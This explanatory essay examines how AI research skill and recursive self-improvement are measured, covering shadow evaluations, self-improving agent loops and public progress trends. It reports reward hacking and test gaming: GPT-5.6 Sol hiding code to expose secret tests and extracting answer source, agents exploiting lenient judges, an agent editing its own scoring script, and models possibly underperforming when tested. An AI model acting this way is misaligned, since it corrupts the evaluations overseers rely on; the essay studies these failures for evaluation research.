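Doubling the time a task takes people also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who treats each doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress will misjudge how fast models are improving.

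In November 2026, METR researchers published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the models did worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, the models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and the METR staff who rated these evaluations considered none of them useful.

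### Research questions without an automatic score

Most tests of research skill set a goal that a computer can check, so that they are easy to run and repeat. Such goals tend to exclude the parts of research that people find hardest to specify, such as choosing a question or recognising a dead end. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for automatic marking biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. This bias affects even software. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.

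One alternative is to have AI systems write research papers and submit them to conferences. But reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only those accepted. If a weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

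Kirgis and colleagues proposed a "shadow evaluation". They give an AI agent the main question from a good research paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the result. The agent can't find the answer online or in its training data, and the reviewers have spent months on that question.

They tried this in mid-2026 with questions from two papers under submission to NeurIPS. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for its running costs, a separate budget for experiments, a computer and full access to the web.

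The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was that the agents gave up on ambitious ideas too soon, after failed tests on small or artificial datasets, and settled for weaker ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, which one of the human reviewers called "a huge leap".

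The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications to their claims, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. These results don't show that AI systems can recognise good research even when they can't produce it, because all the papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

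Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. The agent found a better dataset but again ran weak experiments and made no original contribution. It also used up the $3,000 in just over two days. Seeing similar failures in this second setup makes it less likely that they came from one model or harness.

Two questions are still a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would fail on both of these one time in four. The consistent faults and very low marks are more informative than the number of rejections. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They were co-authors of the study, and some of its lead researchers had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Kirgis and colleagues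 disclosed these possible biases and released the reviews so that others can check them.

It is unclear how much such failures would hold back AI development. Anthropic argues that breakthrough ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an agent with poor research judgement could still speed up development a lot. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research.

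Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. The 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because that test used only moments when they had made a mistake.

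### Outside help and cheating

A model's score can partly reflect the intelligence built into its harness. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a harness they had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The researchers had presumably worked out strategies that suited the first game but not the second, so the model shouldn't get all the credit for the 97.1%.

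This differs from the memory features that helped Astra, which contain no strategies for the games. The distinction isn't always so clear, and a useful check is to try the same harness on tasks its designers have never seen.

A model may also raise its score by cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

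| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting every case of cheating as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts removes data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

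It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but reasoning from the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it, which is the kind of model that tests are most needed to detect.

Cheating was less of a problem in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues checked the agents' records and code and found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results. Human experts were the final judges, so the agents had no hidden tests to extract.

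### What low and high scores support

A low score shows that a system failed under particular conditions. To conclude that the system lacks the ability, a tester would also need grounds to think it would have failed under other reasonable conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model. A model may also underperform when it recognises that it is being tested.

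As an invented example, suppose a tester thinks a system has a 10% chance of having some research skill, and 98% of systems without the skill fail the test. If a poor set-up makes 70% of capable systems fail too, a failure lowers the probability that the system has the skill only from 10% to about 7%. If the tester tries several harnesses, allows plenty of time and gets the failure rate of capable systems down to 10%, a failure lowers the probability to about 1%. The second run in the shadow evaluations was a step in this direction, but it covered only one question and one other harness.

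High scores can be much stronger evidence of research skill. A system that can't optimise code is very unlikely to make a training program 52 times faster by luck, so a system that does this without cheating or copying a known solution must have some skill at optimisation. With access to the code that trains its successor, it might use that skill for self-improvement.

The score is much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's test ends once the computer has timed the final version of the code, so nobody checks whether a system built with the model's changes would be better at finding further improvements. A faster training program might lead to such a system by letting developers train it on more data, or it might only save them money.

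Self-sustaining acceleration also depends on how much of the work the faster part accounts for, as with Engelbart's mouse, and the test doesn't measure this. The remaining improvements may also get harder to find, but Anthropic's task can't be used to measure how quickly that happens because every model gets the same starting code.

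## Experiments that run the improvement loop

Researchers can also let an AI system try to improve an AI system and see what happens. Their experiments repeat the same four steps:

1. The improver proposes a change, such as a new rule for choosing which solution to work on next.
2. A test scores the changed system on a set of tasks.
3. A rule decides whether to keep the change. Usually it keeps any version that beats the best score so far.
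4. The surviving version becomes the starting point for the next change.

Whether the loop can be recursive depends on which agent proposes the next change. If the coding agent from the earlier examples edits its own program, each new version does the next round of editing, so one good edit may help it find others. If a separate agent does all the editing, the program can improve for a hundred rounds while that agent stays the same. The score may rise in both cases.

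### What a rising score can hide

A score can rise even if every proposed change is useless. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work through such a case. Test scores vary a little by luck, and the loop keeps whichever version scores highest. Suppose it tests the original system and 99 changes that make no difference. The second score has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore:

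1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If luck moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the final version will on average score about 5 points higher than the original. On new tasks, the average gain would be zero. This calculation assumes the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Real loops reuse the same tasks, which can make the false gains smaller.

Testing a system on new tasks is not enough to show improvement if the same faulty judge marks the answers. In a self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, but the share that matched hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. In a robotics experiment, the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching the target. The agent's changes kept passing their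 tests, but the robot never completed its task in 123 rounds.

Even a real gain may not come from a better improver. For example, two programs might both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the old improver works on the first program and the new one works on the second, the new one looks eight times as good. The opposite error is just as easy to make, as the coding agent's shrinking gains showed. In most loops the program and its improver change together, so the scores can't separate their effects.

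### Controls that separate the explanations

Several controls can help, and each answers a different question.

| Control | What the tester compares | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | First and last versions on tasks that the loop never used | Whether the system improved |
| Equal resources | The loop and another use of the same budget | Whether the loop was worth its cost |
| Repeated runs | Several complete runs from one starting point | Whether the gain was a fluke |
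| Fixed improver | A run in which the improver can change and one in which it can't | Whether changing the improver helped over the whole run |
| Same-start contest | Old and new improvers on copies of one system, with equal budgets | Whether the new improver is better |

The equal-resources control matters because a system can often do better simply by using more resources. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish between gains from changing a system's state and gains from extra computing on each question. An agent that rewrites its harness may score higher because it makes ten attempts per task instead of one. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a comparison in which automatic rewriting of harnesses did not consistently beat simply using more computing when both had the same budget.

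A fixed-improver control is an ambiguous test of recursion because the two runs start from the same program but soon have different ones to edit. If the run with a changing improver does better, its improver may have become more skilled, or an early edit may have produced a program that was easier to improve. A same-start contest removes this ambiguity by again giving both improvers the same program to edit.

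Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies that ran an improvement loop, 90 of which called their own systems recursively self-improving. Of these 90, only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some relevant comparison, nearly always in favour of the new system. Only four compared improvers from the same starting point with equal budgets. An AI assistant did the first reading of the papers, and it was not very reliable. A third reader settled 177 disagreements between the assistant and a human coder, and sided with the human in 174 of them. An independent coder checked the improver comparisons separately, so the figure of four is more trustworthy than most of the others.

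One of the four contests used the system from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The system edits training data, harnesses and model weights, and can also rewrite the policies it uses to propose those edits. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the test began with two copies of one system. With equal budgets and sealed test data, the original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2. This result is direct evidence of recursion, but only for one step.

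The results of the other three contests were less clear. One found that a learned updater beat its predecessor at improving the same skill file. Another tested a system called MASS and relied on AI judges, one of which had also generated the practice tasks. MASS's scores were flat on two benchmarks scored by running code. The fourth contest tested STOP, a 2023 program that improves other programs and then takes its own code as input. Its self-improved version worked better with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the same loop can be recursive with one model and not with another.

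### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program. It tests its changes on coding benchmarks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept a change only after proving it useful. According to *Dalek*, the agent keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks the next one to modify by its score and by how many descendants it already has. A loop that always edits the best version can get stuck, but the archive lets the search return to a version that scored slightly lower and may have more room to improve.

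Its developers included a fixed-improver control, in which one run could change its improver and another could not. Comparing the runs can show whether self-editing is useful over a whole run, but it can't show that version 50 is a better improver than version 10, because nobody had both versions try to improve the same program.

The design also assumes that an agent which is good at coding tasks will be good at rewriting itself, which is plausible because the agent is made of code. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper (2025) found that an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants. In an invented example, agent X solves 50 tasks and its descendants solve 49, 51 and 52, while agent Y solves 45 and its descendants solve 55, 58 and 60. A loop that selects agents by their own scores would build on X, even though Y's descendants do better.

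The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. Its developers call this measure clade metaproductivity; in biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is a better target for a self-improving system than the agent's own score, but Y's descendants may do well either because Y is a skilled editor or because Y's program is unusually easy to edit. A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking X and Y to edit copies of the same program.

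Much of a coding agent's measured gain may be specific to the tasks used for selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that a later agent, the Mendel Gödel Machine, improved its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used for selection, but gained 10 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks outside the loop. Those are still real improvements, but each is less than a third of the 42-point gain on the selection tasks. For comparison, the study also ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which produced an agent that lost 3.4 points on one of the outside benchmarks.

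### A research agent improves another

AIDE² applies the loop to AI research itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. They work at Weco AI, whose staff had developed the research agent that did the rewriting over two years. That agent also served as the standard of comparison.

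The agent under revision works on three kinds of task: training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. Each task has a fixed dollar budget, which covers the cost of running the agent and its experiments. Its solutions then receive a private score, which the agent never sees and so can't optimise for directly. The human-built agent reads the scores of earlier versions, proposes a rewrite of the best one so far, and keeps the rewrite if the score goes up.

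In eight days the loop tested a starting agent and 99 proposed rewrites. It accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-built agent's 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues treat the seven accepted rewrites as a sustained trend, but their two other complete runs accepted two and four. The three runs averaged 4.3 accepted rewrites, and a loop with 99 useless proposals would be expected to accept 4.2. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore poor evidence that any of them helped.

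The results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence. The table compares the starting agent with agent 47 and agent 85, the versions from steps 47 and 85 of the main run. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent 47 | Agent 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
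| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both later agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the loop. Selecting agents that had scored well by luck would not produce this pattern. The comparison with the human-built agent is closer. The lead on FML-Bench is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 1, effectively a tie, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task.

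The rewrites look like sensible engineering. The starting agent always worked on its best solution and put the whole history of its attempts into each prompt. Agent 85 switches between five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different one on its best solution. It also gives the model a short summary instead of the whole history. On two benchmarks its prompts were typically about 50 times shorter, so the same budget could pay for more attempts.

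The later agents also cheated less. Srikanth and colleagues asked each agent to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speedup survived inside a real training program. The speedup mostly vanished, or the code crashed, in 55% of cases for the starting agent and 32% for agent 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% is more convincing than the difference between 39% and 32%, which is only three cases.

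The main run isn't recursive by the definitions used here, because the same human-built agent proposed every rewrite and none of the agents it improved took over that job. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the program that the next round edits. But a person revising an essay also starts each time from the latest draft, and the essay does none of the revising. The run does show that one AI agent can make another better at AI research tasks, and that the gains carry over to new tasks. To show recursion, an experiment would need to have an improved agent propose the later rewrites.

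### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a same-start contest that they call the ignition test. They reasoned that improvement can accelerate only if a discovered agent runs the loop better than the agent that discovered it. Agent 47 proposed the rewrites in one arm, and the human-built agent proposed them in the other. Both arms began with agent 47 as the program to improve, so only the improver differed. Each arm consisted of three independent runs of 50 steps.

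The average final grade was 0.780 with agent 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Agent 47's arm got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the other arm after about 40, which might mean that agent 47 finds improvements faster. But the runs within each arm varied a lot, and one quick run out of three can shift an average considerably. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and claim only that agent 47 showed no obvious loss of ability compared with the human-built agent.

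Three runs per arm could have revealed only a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that chance changes a run's final grade by about 0.01. The difference between two averages of three runs would then vary by about 0.008, four times the observed gap of 0.002. Showing that a gap this small was real would take roughly 200 runs per arm. Srikanth and colleagues say that even a few more runs would be prohibitively expensive, especially if they also tested each final agent on outside benchmarks.

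The finishing grades were also close to the 0.778 that the main run had reached. There may have been little left to gain on these tasks, so even a much better improver would finish with about the same grade, but sooner. The difference between 20 and 40 steps would fit that explanation, so speed might be a better measure in a larger test.

Nobody ran a third arm with the starting agent in charge of the loop, which would have helped more than extra runs of the first two. Agent 47 differs from the starting agent by five accepted rewrites, and the test can't show whether those rewrites made it a better improver. Matching the human-built agent, the product of two years' work, is a high standard for acceleration, but recursion requires only that an agent be better than its earlier version. If the starting agent had done much worse than agent 47, AIDE² would have produced a case of recursive self-improvement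 even though agent 47 only matched the human-built agent.

### Robots and the ladder of claims

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), applies the same distinctions to robots. Its example is a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. An expert can improve the arm's behaviour by teaching it a recovery movement, but it may still choose the wrong kind of repair for other failures. To fix that, someone has to change its learning procedure, meaning how it collects attempts, judges them and turns them into updates.

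Luo and colleagues put the possible claims in order. The first three are that a robot behaves better, that its experience makes later learning easier, and that its learning procedure itself improves. For recursion, what the system learned from earlier repairs must also make its next revision of the procedure better, and the improver must then use what it gained to help produce its own next improvement. They conclude that existing studies of physical systems support the first three claims but have not yet isolated any gain due to recursion. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly distinguishes improving a capability under a fixed method from changing the method, and notes that gains are harder to attribute when both change together.

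Controlled experiments are harder to run on robots than on programs. A tester can give two improvers identical copies of a program, but a robot's gripper wears down as the first improver practises with it, and restoring the software does not repair that wear. The second improver therefore starts with a slightly different robot. Each extra trial also takes time and supervision.

### Five levels and one training campaign

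Improvement loops can also be classified by how much of the work people have handed over to the system. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level classification that researchers in China published in September 2026. People lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems identify their own weaknesses, decide how to address them, and eventually improve their own method of improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, describes what appears to be the same scale and credits it to Duan and colleagues. It places its own system on the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth.

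The scale is useful for describing who does what, but a high level is not evidence of a strong loop, because a system could handle every step without human help and still get no better at any of them. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design the later stages of training for Nemotron, NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter language model. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different changes to the data and training method, while an eighth ran the unchanged baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance. A supervising agent then read the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round. No human intervened between the initial set-up and the final submission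 to a public competition.

| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry at the time scored 0.87, and the loop's model ranked eighth out of about 4,000. Shi and colleagues are more interested in the third round. The agents raised the internal score to a record by training hard on equation puzzles, the model's weakest subject, but the competition score barely changed. The supervising agent then told the others to stop trying to raise the internal score. In round 4, the internal score fell and the competition score rose.

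Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery, because the loop changed what it counted as evidence. That seems partly right. The supervising agent noticed a gap between the two scores and worked out a useful response, but people had given it fixed rules stating that the competition score was authoritative and that such a gap was a warning sign. The loop also looked up competition scores in every round, and they influenced its choices, so they are not an independent test.

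The case for recursion is weaker still. The model that improved took no part in the research, and each round started from the original code, not the previous winner. Only the written search policy and a log of discoveries carried over. The later policies might describe a better way of doing research, or they might just list what works for this model in this competition. Testing the first and last policies on a different model, with the same budget, would help to show which. Shi and colleagues have run the campaign only once and don't regard it as evidence that recursive self-improvement is close to solved.

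Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense", and pointed out that evolutionary programs have refined themselves for decades. In his view, recursive self-improvement also requires a system to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. Those conditions are reasonable for improvement that continues without people, but they are too strict for recursion itself, since a system that edits only its software can still become better at finding the next edit.

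Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a position between these in a September survey, which has the same title as the July survey by Chen, Wang and Qu. They conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that the studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The contests with MetaRSI and AIDE² are consistent with both findings.

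### Whether these are still behavioural tests

These experiments measure behaviour. AIDE² grades an agent by the solutions it returns, and the ignition test compares the grades of the programs that two improvers produce. Neither requires anyone to understand why the code works.

To set up this comparison, the tester needs saved copies of both improvers and the starting program, control over their budgets, and a record of who proposed each change. An outsider who can only send questions to the current version has none of these. If the company supplies two complete versions, the outsider can give both the same job without examining the internals of either. But to swap only the improver, someone has to know which part of the system it is and be able to move it.

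Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that observation alone can fail to show whether an improver matters. If each state of a system always comes with the same improver, the records can be identical whether or not the improver makes a difference, and even an unlimited record would not settle the question. The tester has to combine an improver with a program that it would not otherwise be paired with. With Moore's sealed machine, the problem was instead that any finite record might be too short.

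Inspecting an agent can also reveal things that its scores do not show. Agent 85 has a rule that penalises suspiciously high scores, apparently to guard against luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They also found that agent 85 had repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was harmless, but an agent that can alter its own scoring might also inflate its grade, and this could not be told apart from real improvement by the grade alone.

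### What carries over to frontier models

Most of these loops do not change the underlying model. In the main run of AIDE², every version of the agent being revised used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and all the gains came from the code around it. Better search and shorter prompts help a model use its existing ability, but there may be a limit to how much they can add. Frontier companies also train new models, which could bring larger gains and affect every part of the research. MetaRSI is closer to what these companies do, because it can train the model that plays every role in its loop.

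The loops also need a score that takes little compute to produce and is calculated the same way in every round. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% improved against a target that a machine could check for free. In a wider count of 55 loops, 53 relied on executable tests, exact answers, simulations or reproducing a reported result. Much of AI research, including choosing which question to study, has no such score.

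Few experiments run long enough to show whether gains build on one another. A-Evolve-Training had four rounds, and AIDE² had 99 proposals but only seven successful rewrites. Showing acceleration would require a series of contests in which improvers begin from the same starting point and each new one beats the last by a growing margin. Even a single contest of this kind has proved too expensive to run to a clear result.

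Shi and colleagues estimate that an experiment on their 30-billion-parameter model costs about 1,000 times as much as one on the small models, of around 124 million parameters, used in most public work. Researchers can repeat runs on small models until random variation averages out, but each repeat on a large model requires another full training run. The same system has also trained models of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but no human results exist for comparison, so those runs show only that the loop can finish at that size.

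Failures may generalise to other models as poorly as successes do, since STOP's results depended on which model it used. With a stronger model, Agent 47 might clearly win the ignition test or might draw again, and three runs per arm can't show which.

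## What public records of AI progress can reveal

Contests between improvers cost too much to run on the largest models, but AI companies already use each model to help build the next, and some of the results are public. If AI is making AI research faster, the whole field should speed up. Outsiders might see the change in benchmark scores and published discoveries without access to any company's code, which would amount to a behavioural test of the industry instead of a single system.

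### Insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagined a virtual society of software intelligences, each clever enough to help build more intelligent successors. He called these intelligences "insiders" and the ordinary people watching from the physical world "outsiders".

Suppose the insiders' computers become ten times as fast and speed up everything in the virtual world equally. Outsiders would see ten years' worth of inventions arrive in one year. But the insiders' clocks would also run ten times as fast, so they would count as many inventions per year as before and notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If the insiders used the extra computing power to add more individuals instead, their society might invent things faster without any individual becoming more intelligent.

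Hutter argues that outsiders could follow an intelligence explosion at first, perhaps by recording events and replaying them in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind. He adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a very efficient society might look like noise too. He concludes that the explosion "might be unobservable".

That conclusion applies to a much later stage than the present. People can still use the latest models and understand their scores, and Hutter expected outsiders to see progress speed up for a while. His two clocks are more relevant now. Public records measure progress against the calendar, and progress per year can rise because the researchers are better or because there are more of them. An observer needs to know how much research went in to tell which is happening.

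### When each doubling comes sooner

The standard growth model relates progress to research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a simple version. The model's key quantity, r, is the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. "Software" means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data, and it has doubled when the same computers can do twice as much useful AI work.

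For example, suppose r is 1 and researchers have put in 100 years of work so far. The next doubling takes another 100 years of work, the one after that takes 200, and the next takes 400. For other values of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Each time the software doubles, those computers can do twice as much research per month, so:

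time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the last but has only twice the workforce, so it takes twice as long. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. Forethought gives an example in which the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet the software still becomes about 30 times better in less than a year. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. A single year of rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, and an observer has to compare the lengths of successive doublings.

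When r is close to 1, it is hard to tell whether doublings are speeding up or slowing down. After a four-month doubling, the next takes about 4.3 months at r = 0.9 and 3.6 months at r = 1.2, a difference of roughly three weeks. Public measurements are far too imprecise to detect this. Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

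The difference becomes easier to see over time. The fifth doubling after the four-month one would take 5.9 months at r = 0.9 but 2.2 months at r = 1.2. By the end of that fifth doubling, though, the software would be 32 times better than it was at the end of the four-month one, and at r = 1.2 that improvement would have taken only 14 months.

The value of r can also change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the observer assumes a particular shape for the whole curve. Moore's problem with the sealed machine is similar, because the machine's first ten responses don't determine its eleventh.

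The paper also stresses generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. In the simplest equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. But if each round takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds can build on one another in a year, so growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time. A steady fall in generation time would be a useful warning sign, but outsiders usually know only a model's release date, which may be long after it finished training.

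### What the benchmark trends show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a capability index that gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

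The index began rising faster in 2024 and has risen at a fairly steady rate since. This looks more like a single speed-up than a process in which each gain comes faster than the last.

However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the same progress can be linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define capability so that each additional point on Epoch's index multiplies it by about 2.7, which makes a steady gain of 14 points a year exponential growth. Nobody has shown which scale best reflects a model's ability to do research.

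Time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, have also been growing faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. But the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months (about 128 days) for horizons at an 80% success rate, so the estimated speed-up depends on the data and success rate used. METR's tasks are also too short to measure the best recent models reliably.

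A time horizon can rise sharply without a similar rise in general ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. A system that improves from one mistake in every 100 steps to one in every 1,000 can work ten times as long between mistakes, but the share of steps it gets right rises only from 99% to 99.9%. If it stopped making mistakes on these tasks altogether, its horizon would be infinite, but it might still be unable to do anything harder.

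Naam compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI published about its own research. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models reached 80% success without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. The July result was no better than the average for the period. Naam estimates from Epoch's index that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage benchmark tasks 16 times as long, about four hours, at the same success rate.

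Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ. OpenAI's staff may also have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a four-hour benchmark horizon as four hours of independent AI research.

### Bugs, theorems and algorithms

If AI is speeding up research, people should be making discoveries faster, whatever the benchmarks show. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in the rate around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush checked the results but warn that mistakes probably remain.

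The clearest change was in security. The table shows how many security flaws four software projects or companies disclosed.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to date shown | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

Serious flaws also increased, so the rise was not only in trivial ones. In June 2026, notable organisations published about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity. That was more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April (Epoch AI, 2026).

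It is less clear how much of the rise AI caused. AI gets credit for about half of the flaws in cURL and OpenSSL but for barely 1% of Microsoft's. Some people may have found flaws with AI without saying so. Companies may also have spent more on ordinary bug-hunting because they feared attackers who use AI.

In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on the main online archive roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. That may not mean twice as many worthwhile results, so Cunningham and Rush also checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. In 2026, AI helped solve two problems on these lists and half of a third. Cunningham and Rush consider this weak evidence of acceleration, because few of the listed problems get solved in any year.

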